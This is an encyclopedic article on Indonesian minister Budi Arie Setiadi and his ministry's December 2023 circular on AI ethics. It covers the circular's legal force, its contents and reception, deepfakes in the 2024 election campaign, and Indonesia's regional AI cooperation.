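# Budi Arie Setiadi and Indonesia's 2023 circular on AI ethics

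## The minister, his ministry and the rules it could issue

Budi Arie Setiadi (born 1969) is an Indonesian politician who served as Minister of Communication and Informatics from 17 July 2023 to 20 October 2024, the last fifteen months of Joko Widodo's presidency. When he took office, ChatGPT had been public for less than eight months and a presidential election was seven months away. In December 2023 he signed Circular No. 9 of 2023, his ministry's guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and said that a binding rule would follow. Indonesia had no law on AI, so what the state expected of companies that built or used it depended a good deal on what the ministry wrote and what its minister said he would do next.

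### From Projo to the cabinet

Before becoming minister, Budi Arie studied communications at the University of Indonesia and worked as a journalist from 1994 to 2001, during which time he co-founded the business weekly *Kontan*. He then ran a telecommunications company, Mandiri Telekomunikasi Utama, until 2009. In the same years he rose in the Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle (PDIP), headed its research and development department, and ran unsuccessfully for parliament in 2009.

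Budi Arie's influence came from Projo, a volunteer group he co-founded in August 2013 to back Joko Widodo for president. Projo campaigned for Widodo in 2014 and 2019. When Widodo then gave a cabinet seat to Prabowo Subianto, whom he had just beaten, Projo's secretary general announced that the group would dissolve in protest. On 25 October 2019, two days after naming that cabinet, Widodo made Budi Arie deputy minister for villages, disadvantaged regions and transmigration, and Budi Arie called off the dissolution.

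Johnny G. Plate lost his post as communications minister after his arrest in May 2023 in a corruption case over inflated costs for mobile phone towers in remote areas. Mahfud MD, a coordinating minister, ran the ministry until July, when President Widodo gave it to Budi Arie in a reshuffle. Many observers thought Widodo was placing loyalists in the government before the February 2024 election. Their interpretation matters for AI policy because the ministry decides which online content Indonesians can reach, including political content, and one of the first plans Budi Arie announced was a body to supervise what people post on social media.

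After winning the election, Prabowo kept Budi Arie in government but made him minister of cooperatives, a post with no responsibility for AI rules, which he held from 21 October 2024 to 8 September 2025. Nafian (2026), in *Kata PDIP soal Budi Arie dan Eks Ajudan Jokowi Diperiksa Kasus Makar*, reported for the news site IDN Times that police questioned Budi Arie on 27 November 2026 as a witness in an alleged treason case against the former national police chief, Listyo Sigit Prabowo. According to Yunizar (2026), in *Budi Arie Hanya Kenal Jenderal Listyo Sigit di Kasus Dugaan Makar*, Budi Arie said he had a citizen's duty to help the investigation. He also said that the only suspect he knew was Listyo, a colleague in two cabinets, and that they had not been in contact after he left office.

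### What Kominfo controlled

Indonesians knew the ministry as Kominfo, short for Kementerian Komunikasi dan Informatika. It descends from the Department of Information, which the new republic set up in August 1945. President Abdurrahman Wahid abolished the department in 1999, and President Megawati Sukarnoputri brought it back in another form in 2001. The ministry handles digital communications, government information and the blocking of websites. In October 2024 the incoming government renamed it the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi, and appointed Meutya Hafid as minister. Komdigi now has a directorate for artificial intelligence and new technologies.

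Kominfo's strongest power over technology companies was compulsory registration. Government Regulation No. 71 of 2019 requires every electronic system operator (*penyelenggara sistem elektronik*, or PSE) to register with the state. The term covers public bodies and private companies, and in practice includes anyone who runs a website, an app or another online service. In 2022 the ministry told all internet services active in Indonesia, including foreign ones, to register or be blocked. That July it blocked PayPal, Yahoo, the game shop Steam and several others that had not complied, then restored access to PayPal, Yahoo and Steam by 2 August. Komdigi still blocks services that fail to register. In February 2026 it cut off the login system of Wikipedia and its sister sites because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs them, had not registered.

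When Budi Arie took office, it was unsettled whether this power covered AI chatbots. *Creative and ICT*, a market report by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), noted that as of July 2023 the Indonesian government had not decided whether ChatGPT counted as an electronic system, and that ChatGPT had not registered. In the report's reading, ChatGPT would have to register once it earned money in Indonesia, for instance from paid subscriptions, and would then come under Indonesian tax and content supervision. With this power the ministry could block a chatbot in Indonesia or press its owner to remove material, but the power gave it no standard for how a company should train a model, test it or explain its output.

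Budi Arie's deputy minister, Nezar Patria, also often spoke for Kominfo on AI, so a position that the press credits to "Kominfo" in these years may well have come from him. Nezar stayed on as first deputy minister under the next minister, Meutya Hafid, and the ministry's work on AI had more continuity across the change of president than the change of minister suggests.

### The kinds of rule, from strongest to weakest

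Indonesia ranks its rules, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one. Four kinds matter for AI policy.

| Kind of rule | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law (*undang-undang*) | The House of Representatives (DPR) and the president, jointly | Everyone, the government included |
| Presidential regulation (*peraturan presiden*, Perpres) | The president | Everyone within its subject; it can direct all ministries |
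| Ministerial regulation (*peraturan menteri*) | One minister | People and companies active in that ministry's field |
| Circular (*surat edaran*) | A minister, or another senior official | At most, the parties it addresses |

A government regulation, which the president issues to carry out a law, ranks below a law and above a presidential regulation. The 2019 rule on registration is one example. A ministerial regulation is binding only if a higher rule calls for it or if it falls within the minister's own authority. It cannot create a crime, because at national level only a law can do that. A minister who wants prison terms for some misuse of AI therefore has to go through parliament.

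Circulars are outside the ranking. The Indonesian law firm AHP wrote in *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence*, its client briefing on the 2023 circular, that a circular "is not among the official regulatory forms". The firm describes circulars as inward-looking and binding only on their specific addressees. Ministries normally use them to tell officials or regulated businesses how to act under existing rules. A circular can still influence companies in practice, since a company that depends on a ministry for its licence has reason to read the ministry's letters carefully, but that influence comes from the ministry's other powers.

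Budi Arie could sign only the bottom two kinds, ministerial regulations and circulars. He needed the DPR to pass a law, and a presidential regulation required the president and, in practice, the other ministries whose work it would touch. A ministerial regulation was also limited, because AI is used in fields outside any one ministry's authority. Banks and lending apps, for example, answer to the Financial Services Authority (OJK), which issued its own AI guidelines for financial technology companies at almost the same time as Kominfo's circular, as AHP pointed out. A Kominfo rule on AI in hospitals or schools would have met the same difficulty. A circular avoided most of these problems and was the quickest rule a minister could issue, but it was also the weakest.

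### What already applied to AI in mid-2023

Indonesia did have a plan for AI. On 10 August 2020 the Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology (BPPT), a state research body, launched the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which runs from 2020 to 2045, the centenary of independence. Its broad aim is to move the economy from natural resources towards innovation. By MFAT's account it has four areas of work:

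- ethics and policy
- infrastructure and data
- training people
- industrial research and innovation

It focuses that work on five sectors: health, government services, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. The obstacles it lists are the dominance of imported technology, disruption to jobs and the misuse of data.

The strategy is a guideline and imposes no duties on companies. It acknowledged the shortage of rules and proposed a data ethics board to oversee AI, write regulations and set national standards. By mid-2023, work had started on turning the strategy into binding rules, but at the National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN) rather than Kominfo. BRIN, which had absorbed BPPT, opened a research centre for AI and cybersecurity in 2022, and the centre's tasks included drafting AI regulations. KORIKA, a body that joins government, industry, universities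 and community groups, was helping. MFAT expected a presidential regulation as early as the end of 2023, with the detailed implementing rules in effect by the end of 2025. Budi Arie therefore took over a ministry with wide powers over the internet while another agency was responsible for the main draft on AI.

Two general laws that were not written for AI also applied to it. The older is the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 (the ITE Law), which covers online content, electronic contracts and the systems that carry them. It makes it an offence to spread several kinds of content, such as defamation and incitement to hatred, whether a person or a program composed the material. An amendment in 2016 gave the government express authority to block unlawful content or order operators to block it. The law also defines an "electronic agent", a concept that lawyers have stretched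 to cover AI, as a device within an electronic system that acts on electronic information automatically and is operated by a person. The operator generally bears the legal consequences of a transaction carried out by an electronic agent, unless the user was at fault. This rule roughly settles who is responsible when an automated shop assistant sells something at the wrong price, but it helps much less when a language model gives bad medical advice, because there may be no transaction.

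Budi Arie signed the circular before the second amendment to the ITE Law added Article 40A. That article lets the government order an operator to adjust its system or take other specific action for the sake of a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem. AHP understood its wording to be deliberately broad so that it could fit any situation.

The newer law, the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 (the PDP Law), dealt more directly with what AI systems do. It governs how companies and public bodies collect and use information about people, including personal data used to train a model. Article 10 gives people a right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal consequences or a significant effect on them, such as the refusal of a loan by a scoring program. Article 34 requires an organisation to assess the risks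 before it starts automated decision-making of that kind. But the law gave organisations two years to comply, and that period ended on 17 October 2024, three days before Budi Arie left the ministry. For nearly all of his term, organisations were therefore still preparing for the most relevant safeguards in Indonesian law.

The law was less clear on copyright. According to MFAT in 2023, Indonesian law tended to deny protection to text from ChatGPT because no human or legal entity had created it. After the circular came out, AHP still listed three questions as open: whether a developer may train a model on other people's protected work, who counts as the author of a machine's output, and who owns that output.

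The only binding rule that mentioned AI ethics by name was an obscure one, Kominfo's Ministerial Regulation No. 3 of 2021. It set the conditions for businesses under code 62015, programming based on artificial intelligence, in the 2020 edition of Indonesia's standard business classification, the KBLI. A company chooses its KBLI codes when it applies for a business licence, and the codes determine which conditions it must meet. The regulation covers consultation, analysis and programming, and its examples of AI are machine learning, natural language processing and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). One of its requirements, in AHP's translation, is that a company "prepare and implement internal company policy on data and ethics of artificial intelligence".

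So a binding duty on AI ethics existed more than two years before the circular, in a ministerial regulation that Kominfo had issued. The duty was narrow. It required companies to have a policy and follow it, which a short, vague document could arguably satisfy. It also applied to a licence category, so it depended on the code a company had registered under and not on what the company did with AI. A developer that sold face-recognition software under code 62015 had to have an ethics policy, but this regulation did not require one from a lender, an online marketplace or a government office that bought the software and used it on the public. In December 2023, Kominfo addressed Circular No. 9 to the 62015 companies and also to public and private electronic system operators, a far larger group.

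## The 2023 circular on AI ethics: contents, force and reception

### From a speech in Bali to a signed text

Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, was the first to announce the circular. On 30 August 2023, he told a data protection forum in Badung, Bali, that Kominfo would write ethical guidelines for AI and issue them as a circular. Rochman and Adji (2023), in *Ministry drafting AI use guidelines to protect personal data*, reported the speech for the state news agency, Antara. Nezar's main concern was scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, which developers use to collect training data. He said developers had to respect copyright and personal data when scraping. An article on the legal news site Mondaq credits the announcement to the minister, but the words Antara quoted are Nezar's.

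At a conference on 5G networks on 21 September, Budi Arie gave a different reason for the guidelines. According to VOI's *See The Great Potential Of AI In Indonesia, Kominfo Prepares Ethical Guidelines*, he was worried about deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. He said people could use them to deceive or defraud the public.

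Kominfo spent November collecting comments. In the middle of the month, an official said that civil society, industry and academics were still sending theirs (Isaac, 2023, *Ministry Communication and Informatics prepares AI ethics guidelines guaranteeing security and rights*). On 27 November the ministry held a discussion with interested parties. Nezar said there that the country also needed to start thinking about legally binding rules, according to the ministry's own magazine, Kominfo Next (*Artificial Intelligence Wujud Baru Teknologi*, 2023).

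On 5 December he called the circular a soft regulation and "just an ethical reference", as translated in Alfarizi and Febriati's *Indonesia to Issue Circular on AI Code of Ethics This Month* (2023), in the magazine Tempo. For stricter rules, he pointed to the ITE Law and the PDP Law, as The Jakarta Post's *Communications ministry to release AI guideline this month* (2023) reported. Budi Arie was less definite. On 13 December, six days before he signed the circular, he said that the guideline might be a circular or a ministerial regulation, depending on "the need", according to Tempo's *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A ministerial regulation would have been binding, so the minister was publicly leaving open whether the guideline would be binding.

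The draft addressed only companies licensed under KBLI 62015, the business code for AI-based programming. According to *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia*, a briefing by the law firm HBT, Kominfo added all public and private electronic system operators that engage in AI-based programming. The draft had six values: inclusivity, humanity, security, democracy, transparency, and credibility with accountability. The final version dropped democracy and added accessibility, personal data protection, sustainable development and intellectual property.

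The final text covers accidents in less detail than the draft. Reuters' *Indonesia drafts ethics guidance for AI developers* (2023) described a draft that advised developers to plan for "AI use disasters", including how to report and recover from them, though the draft did not define the term. In the signed version, developers need only pay attention to risk and crisis management.

Budi Arie signed the circular on 19 December and launched it at the ministry on 22 December. ANTARA reported that he cited biased information and the loss of jobs to automation as reasons for it. He also said that it applied to foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, such as Meta and Google. Djawanews printed his remark in Indonesian, in which he said mildly that the platforms "ought to pay attention" (*harusnya mereka memperhatikan*) to the ethical guidance. VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular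 On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023) carried the same remark in English and mentioned no consequence for a platform that ignored the guidance.

### The text

The circular defines AI as a form of programming on a computer device that carries out precise processing or analysis of data. The definition does not mention learning, prediction or autonomy, so read literally it would cover a payroll program. HBT considered it broader than the definitions used in the European Union, Australia and Singapore. A list of techniques narrows it a little in practice: machine learning, natural language processing, expert systems, deep learning, robotics, neural networks and "other subsets". "Implementation" of AI includes research, product development, marketing and use.

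The nine values follow. The computer magazine InfoKomputer reprinted them with the clauses on practice and responsibility.

| Value | What companies and operators should do |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Have regard to equality, justice and peace when producing information and innovations for the common good |
| Humanity | Protect human rights, social relations, beliefs and opinions |
| Security | Keep users and their data safe, and put users' rights first so that nobody suffers harm |
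| Accessibility | Avoid discrimination and give every user an equal right of access |
| Transparency | Be open about the data used, to prevent its misuse |
| Credibility and accountability | Make sure that information from AI is trustworthy, and answer for it, when it reaches the public |
| Personal data protection | Follow the existing law on personal data |
| Sustainable development and environment | Weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things |
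| Intellectual property | Follow the existing law on intellectual property |

Five of the nine entries use the verb *perlu*, "need to", and none requires a test or a document or sets a deadline. The entries on personal data and intellectual property only repeat that existing law applies. Under transparency, companies "may" (*dapat*) tell entitled users how they handle data, so even this disclosure is optional. At the launch, Nezar said that a transparent producer would at least declare that a product came from generative AI. Such a rule would be useful, but the transparency entry is about data and doesn't mention labelling.

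The circular then sets out six clauses on practice. Companies should work under a code of ethics and protect privacy. Developers should help educate the public in the ethical and social aspects of AI as well as in technical skills. Two clauses describe AI's purpose as supporting human activity and making users more creative. The last assigns supervision jointly to the government, providers and users, without naming an agency or a procedure.

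The circular then sets out seven responsibilities:

- protect the public, particularly in the use of data
- ensure that AI does not determine policy or take decisions "concerning humanity"
- prevent racism and all other actions that harm people
- use AI to improve innovation and problem-solving
- meet regulatory duties on AI, so as to protect users' safety and rights in digital media
- provide information about the technology's development, to prevent harm to users, Kominfo or the public
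- pay attention to risk management and crisis management

### Whether AI may take decisions about people

The clause on decisions comes closest to a prohibition, but its translators disagree about what it prohibits. AHP and HBT render it as a rule that AI must not be the "sole determinant" of such policies and decisions. On that reading, a bank may let a program recommend refusing a loan if a person also takes part in the decision.

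InfoKomputer's reprint of the Indonesian text has no word for "sole". Companies must ensure that AI does not operate *sebagai penentu kebijakan dan/atau pengambil keputusan yang menyangkut kemanusiaan* ("as a determiner of policy or a maker of decisions that concern humanity"). The reprint contains scanning errors, such as "expert sAstem", so a lost word is possible. But "sole" is also missing from ANTARA's account of the launch and from the minister's summary in Susanto (2023), *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry*. "Sole" is probably the lawyers' interpretation, perhaps influenced by the PDP Law, which refers to decisions based solely on automated processing.

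The other difficulty is the word *kemanusiaan*, which means humanity or humaneness, not simply "people". The circular does not specify whether a loan, a school place or a job is a matter of *kemanusiaan*. AHP wrote "human livelihood", which would include all three, while a narrower reading would limit the clause to matters of life, liberty and dignity. The literal text therefore sets stricter limits than AHP's version on what a machine may do, but it is less clear about when those limits apply.

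OJK, the financial regulator, handled the same problem more practically in its guide for financial technology companies, published on 4 December 2023. HBT describes a "human-on-the-loop" approach, in which companies keep the knowledge and ability to control an AI process and can explain it to customers. This allows automated lending under supervision. Both documents apply to a lending app that develops its own scoring model, and they are consistent only if Kominfo's clause should include "sole", which is a fair argument for the lawyers' reading.

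OJK's guide is also more detailed. Its principles are that AI should follow Pancasila (the five principles of Indonesia's state philosophy), bring benefits, be fair and accountable, be transparent and explainable, and be robust and secure. AHP counts 37 supporting factors. One practical demand is a means of recovery after a cyberattack. According to the law firm MoFo, OJK wrote the guide with four fintech associations and meant it to inform the industry's own codes of conduct. Like the circular, the guide is voluntary, but OJK supervises the companies concerned.

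### What force it has

"This circular is not legally binding but rather serves as a guideline", Budi Arie said at the launch, according to ANTARA's English report (2023). ANTARA also reported that companies violating the circular could still face penalties under applicable regulations. Nobody can be punished for violating the circular itself. For example, a company that leaks personal data may ignore the circular's value of security and also break the PDP Law, but any penalty would come from the law.

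The circular has somewhat more weight for companies under KBLI 62015. Kominfo's 2021 regulation already required these companies to have an ethics policy, and HBT treats the circular as guidance on what to put in it. Officials can now check such a policy against the circular's nine headings.

AHP reported that a senior ministry official, whom it did not name, suggested Kominfo could use Article 40A of the amended ITE Law against operators that disregarded AI ethics. An order to adjust a system would make the voluntary guidance binding on the company that received it. The order would still need to rest on the article's own aims, and the circular could at most help explain what one of them, an "accountable" digital ecosystem, means for AI. The amendment's preamble mentions an "ethical" digital space (Republik Indonesia, 2024), which gives the official's reading some support. AHP did not report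 that the ministry had issued any such order.

In January 2024, Nezar suggested another way the circular could have an effect (InfoKomputer, 2024). He thought that if a case involving AI reached court under the ITE Law, the PDP Law or the Copyright Law, a company that had followed the circular's values could expect a lighter sentence, and one that had flouted them a heavier one. This is Nezar's prediction. Judges may well consider such conduct, but a circular cannot oblige them to do so.

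### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose that in February 2024 a Jakarta company licensed under code 62015 sells a program that scores job applications. A supermarket chain uses it and automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. The program learned from the chain's past hiring, and it gives low scores to applicants from Papua, whom the chain had seldom hired.

Under the circular, the seller should have an ethics policy, prevent racism, manage risks and provide information that helps to prevent harm. The automatic rejections also break the clause on decisions if a job counts as a matter of *kemanusiaan*. The chain could fix that by having a recruiter review the scores if the law firms' reading is right, but the literal text would require it to make the program advisory. It is doubtful that the circular covers the chain at all. The chain's recruitment website probably makes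 it an electronic system operator, and "implementation" includes use, but HBT reads the circular as applying only to operators engaged in AI programming.

Binding law imposes different duties. The 2021 regulation requires the seller to have and apply an ethics policy, but does not specify its contents. The Manpower Law of 2003 entitles job seekers to equal opportunity without discrimination, which is relevant to the chain whether a person or a program rejects them. Under the ITE Law and the 2019 regulation on electronic systems, the program is an "electronic agent". SSEK's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* (2024), another law firm's briefing, explains that the program's operator must follow general principles such as prudence and security. The seller and the chain could dispute which of them was the operator, and so liable, and which was the negligent user.

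The PDP Law fits the case best. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) notes that profiling under that law includes the use of a person's work history, talents and location. A rejected applicant could probably use the right to object to automated decisions, because losing a job opportunity is plausibly a significant effect. But in February 2024, organisations still had eight months to comply.

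Kominfo could not fine anyone under the circular. It could check whether the seller had the ethics policy that its licence requires. If the official quoted by AHP was right, it could also use Article 40A to order the seller to change the program, provided the seller was an electronic system operator. The labour authorities could take up the discrimination. The applicant would naturally have complained to a data protection authority, but Indonesia had none, and by January 2025 Baker McKenzie still recorded neither an authority nor any enforcement over automated decisions. The applicant could sue, but would first have to find out that a program had made the decision, and the circular gives no right to be told.

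### Reception

Lawyers were mostly content with guidelines as a first step. AHP called them appropriate for now, in line with the worldwide trend, and useful to developers without curbing a young industry. This view is not disinterested, since the likely readers of a law firm's client briefing are companies that such rules would bind. SSEK, another law firm, however, concluded that Indonesia still needed specific legislation. HBT welcomed the circular as a "significant proactive step" but added that Singapore's principles seemed more focused and practical.

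Critics found the circular vague. Rianthi and Kurniawan (2025), in *Problems of Legal Certainty in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it did not specify who is liable for an AI system's errors, set rules for particular industries such as banking, or explain clearly what responsible AI involves. They expected these gaps to deter some businesses from using AI and allow others to misuse it. Their study analyses only legal texts, so it contains no evidence that either has happened, and it gets the circular's title wrong. Part of their criticism is also misplaced, because a circular could not have created new liability however well Kominfo wrote it. Their criticism about clarity is stronger, because Kominfo could have included examples, a model policy or a checklist in a voluntary document but did not. Tomofuji (2025), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, likewise found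 no concrete compliance requirements in the circular.

Nezar acknowledged in January 2024 that many people were asking Kominfo what use the circular was. He answered that "soft regulation" could guide companies and provide a base for stronger rules later. Wahyudi Djafar, director of the human rights organisation ELSAM, supported him at the same event, calling the circular a useful lesson in proceeding by stages. Wahyudi had called for stronger regulation two months earlier to address bias and disinformation, so he was supporting the circular as a first step. Their defence is reasonable, but it depends on stronger rules following.

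Janitra Haryanto (2024), in *Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem*, called the voluntary principles a strategic move and asked which institution was in charge. Kominfo had its circular and OJK its guide, while BRIN was still drafting its presidential regulation and the cyber agency BSSN was working on its own ethical standards. Budi Arie could not have settled this with a circular, however well drafted. A company building an AI system for hospitals or banks would have had several sets of principles to follow and nobody to tell it which took precedence.

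Later criticism turned to rights and accountability. In a civil-society position paper of August 2025, the digital rights organisation EngageMedia (2025) asked the government to base AI governance on human rights. The circular mentions human rights once, under humanity, but gives people no way to complain if an AI system violates their rights. Sianturi, Syahrasyid and Setiawan, writing at Gadjah Mada University, found that the circular and OJK's 2025 guidance for banks fall short of the comprehensive rules on algorithmic accountability that they think Indonesia needs. In *Pemantauan Media 2025*, another EngageMedia publication, Desyana and Nasution (2025) still described the circular as a hoped-for basis for responsible regulation, two years after its launch.

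The government rated the circular more highly. On 4 December 2024 Meutya Hafid, Budi Arie's successor, said that Indonesia was one of the first countries in ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to issue a circular on AI ethics, according to VOI's *Not Yet Making Strict Regulations, Komdigi Admits Indonesia Lacks AI Supporting Infrastructure*. Singapore had released model frameworks for AI governance by 2020, at least three years before the circular. Kominfo knew this, because Nezar had cited Singapore's framework as an example while his staff were drafting. Meutya's claim may be fair for a voluntary national text in a bloc of ten countries, but Indonesia was following Singapore, whose guidance was already more practical.

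Ary Fitria Nandini, who drafts legislation in the ministry's legal bureau, gave a more modest assessment of the circular when she answered a student's questions about it after the ministry had become Komdigi. In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, she wrote that the ministry had chosen a circular because it was quick and filled a legal gap while proper legislation took longer. She cited the National Archives' rules on official documents as the circular's legal basis and wrote that its normative force was limited. The government was now drafting a presidential regulation on AI ethics, she wrote, because Indonesia did not yet have national, systematic ethical guidelines.

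## AI fakes in the 2024 election, and work with ASEAN and UNESCO

The circular was written for companies, but Budi Arie's public warnings about AI in late 2023 were mostly about voters. Indonesians would elect a president and a parliament on 14 February 2024, in their first national election since cheap tools for faking voices and faces became widely available.

### The warning of October 2023

On 19 October 2023, two months before he signed the circular, Budi Arie said in Jakarta that AI could set people against each other during the election. He gave the example of someone imitating your voice and faking your image to spread slander. ANTARA News' *Pemilu 2024, Menkominfo ingatkan bahaya penyalahgunaan AI* quoted him, in colloquial Indonesian, as saying people might *berantem* (fight) over something AI had produced. The English version from Polri (2023), the national police's news service,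 added that the government was studying and developing regulations on AI. Budi Arie promised to tackle hoaxes, slander and hate speech through technology, "cultural approaches" and democratic values.

Budi Arie worried more about public order than about deceived voters. These concerns overlap but call for different rules. A ministry that fears unrest will look for inflammatory posts and remove them. Protecting voters from deception also means deciding what parties and candidates may publish, which in Indonesia is mainly the job of the General Elections Commission (KPU). The two best-known fakes of the campaign period tested both approaches.

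### President Widodo speaking Mandarin

In October 2023 a video that appeared to show President Widodo giving a speech in fluent Mandarin spread on social media. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, Kominfo's director general of informatics applications, declared it misleading on 26 October. His staff had matched it to a video that the Washington-based U.S.-Indonesia Society uploaded to YouTube on 13 November 2015. According to Lahur (2023) in *Kominfo Ministry Asserts Jokowi's Speech in Chinese Produced by Deepfake*, the pictures were identical, but Widodo spoke Indonesian in the original.

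The comparison proved that the Mandarin was false, but it was weaker evidence of how the clip was made. Semuel said only that the editing "allegedly" involved deepfake technology. He did not name the maker or any law the maker had broken. He asked the public to read critically, avoid spreading false content, and rely on government websites and credible media.

Budi Arie addressed the case the following week. He called deepfakes "an extraordinary sophistication of hoaxes" and asked news organisations to help counter them, because a fake like this one could leave a bad impression if nobody corrected it, VOI reported. His deputy, Nezar Patria, also cited the video as an example of how deepfakes threaten political information, according to a separate VOI report. The ministry's known response was a correction by Semuel and these two public warnings. A correction was a reasonable remedy because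 the original footage was public and anybody could compare it with the fake. A cloned voice in a supposedly private phone call would have been much harder to disprove.

### Suharto campaigning for Golkar

The second fake had a known sponsor. On 7 January 2024 Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a three-minute video in which the former president Suharto asked Indonesians to vote for Golkar's candidates. Suharto ruled for 32 years, with Golkar as his party, and died in 2008. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* cited an Indonesian news report that the party had made the video. BenarNews dated the post to both Sunday and 6 January, but that Sunday was 7 January, the date given in Baharudin's *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (2024). The video had 4.2 million views on X within five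 days. Chen reported for CNN that it later passed 4.7 million there and spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Erwin said the video was meant to remind people how important their votes were.

Few viewers would have believed that Suharto was alive and campaigning. The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* (2024) described the video as fairly easy to debunk. The dispute was about whether a party may make a dead man appear to say things he never said, particularly one whose government committed serious human rights abuses. Some X users called the video a lie and questioned Erwin's ethics.

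BenarNews' long account of the controversy contains no comment from Budi Arie and mentions no action by his ministry against the video. The only Kominfo measure it mentions is the previous month's circular, which it describes as advisory. The circular was of little use here because it addressed companies and operators that program AI, and so did not obviously cover a politician who posted a finished video. The KPU had rules against hate speech, defamation and false information in online campaigning, but none on AI. The video did not fit those rules well because, although Suharto never said the words, hardly anyone believed he had.

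Kominfo nevertheless presented the circular as part of its answer to deepfakes. Usman Kansong, its director general of public information and communication, told the government technology news site GovInsider in *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes* that fakes had also impersonated the party leader Surya Paloh and the presidential candidate Anies Baswedan. Another fake showed a former health minister apparently promoting an unregistered drug. The voluntary circular might persuade some developers to add safeguards to their tools, but it could not stop anonymous users from misusing them.

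The ministry depended on the ITE Law for legal force. According to InfoKomputer's *Cara Kominfo Cegah Penyebaran Berita Hoaks yang Dibuat oleh AI*, Usman said that Kominfo was monitoring AI under existing rules and would consider whether they needed updating, as with the ITE Law, which was then under revision. He invited the public to report cloned voices and faces used for political disinformation. This system dealt with complaints about content but did not settle whether a party could openly use a deepfake as an advertisement.

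### How many hoaxes, and how many of them were AI

Budi Arie gave several counts of election hoaxes, and they measured different things.

| Date he spoke | Period | What he reported |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | 1 January to 26 October 2023 | 98 hoax "issues", against ten in all of 2022 |
| 19 January 2024 | The campaign so far | Far fewer hoax issues than in the 2019 election |
| 19 March 2024 | 17 July 2023 to 18 March 2024 | 3,235 hoaxes, of which the ministry had removed 1,971 |

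The October figures come from Tempo's *Communication Ministry Says Election-Related Hoaxes Increase Tenfold This Year* (2023). The "tenfold" rise compares a quiet year with the run-up to an election, so some rise was to be expected. The comparison with 2019 in Republika's *Ministry of Communication Encourages Smart Campaign Society for Peaceful Elections* (2024) is more useful because it covers two elections. But it came almost four weeks before voting day, and a ministry can find fewer hoaxes because it has changed how it looks for them.

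The March total, in ANTARA News' *Menkominfo turunkan 1.971 berita hoaks di medsos tentang pemilu* (2024), covers the period from the day Budi Arie took office. It probably counts individual posts rather than "issues", since it is so much larger than the October total. An issue is a single false claim that many posts may repeat. His use of the word *sebaran* ("spread") also suggests this. The ministry removed about 61 per cent of what it found and stamped the rest "hoax" because it did not consider that content too dangerous.

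None of these figures separates AI fakes from ordinary false claims, so they cannot show how common deepfakes were. They also leave out how many people saw a post before it was removed. The ministry itself screened the posts and judged which were dangerous enough to remove, so its removal count is a better measure of its own activity than of how much false content there was.

In ANTARA News' *Dua langkah Kemenkominfo tangani hoaks Pemilu 2024 di ruang digital*, Budi Arie described two responses to hoaxes. The ministry used takedowns, and it used a "counter-narrative", or public rebuttal, for hoaxes that were causing alarm and might divide people. This focus on division fits his October warning about conflict and would help explain why a party's nostalgic advertisement drew no visible response, although the ministry did not give that reason.

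The critics BenarNews interviewed wanted rules for campaigns and directed their demands largely to the election authorities. Gugum Ridho Putra, of the Concerned Team for Election Advocacy, feared that unregulated AI could become a tool of "unlimited political propaganda". Jeirry Sumampow, who coordinates the Indonesian Voters Committee, asked for clarity on whether campaigns could use moving, talking images or people who had died. Nurul Amalia, of the Association for Elections and Democracy, proposed more specifically that the KPU and the election supervisory agency jointly write rules for social media campaigns, requiring a disclaimer on any content made with AI. Such a rule would have covered the Suharto video and the cartoon images of Prabowo and his running mate, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, that their campaign made with AI.

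Wasisto Raharjo Djati, a political researcher at BRIN, thought the use of AI in the campaign was still reasonable, although future elections would need special rules on content. According to BenarNews, he also considered the campaigns free of AI misinformation until the Suharto video. That is hard to reconcile with Usman's list of fakes, unless one counts only what the campaigns published.

The case against Kominfo over deepfakes is therefore limited. The ministry corrected a fake of the president within days, and it had no authority to write campaign rules for the KPU. But Budi Arie had warned about deepfakes, and the guidance he issued before the vote was addressed to companies. He could have publicly asked the election authorities for a labelling rule, which Nurul's group was already proposing.

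### Who spoke for Indonesia in Singapore

Singapore hosted the fourth ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) on 1 and 2 February 2024, two weeks before the election, and the region adopted its first common guidance on AI there. In late 2023, Singapore's ambassador, Kwok Fook Seng, had brought Budi Arie an invitation from Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. OpenGov Asia reported that Budi Arie talked with Kwok about the digital economy, personal data and data security, and said Indonesia could learn from how Singapore identifies and verifies harmful content and explains it to the public.

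There is no sign that Budi Arie took part in the Singapore meeting itself, and neither the ministers' joint statement nor the Singapore government's announcement names him. The Indonesian speaker was Mira Tayyiba, Kominfo's secretary general. ANTARA, citing a ministry press release, quoted her call for "steadfast collaboration" and for an inclusive digital ASEAN that left nobody behind. She also spoke at the gala dinner, where she celebrated five Indonesian prizes for digital projects, according to SEAToday's *Indonesia Win Five Awards at ASEAN Digital Awards 2024* (2024). A memorandum on digital cooperation between Kominfo and Singapore's communications ministry was ready in the same week, but MDDI's *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024), a release from that Singapore ministry under its present name, does not name the signatories.

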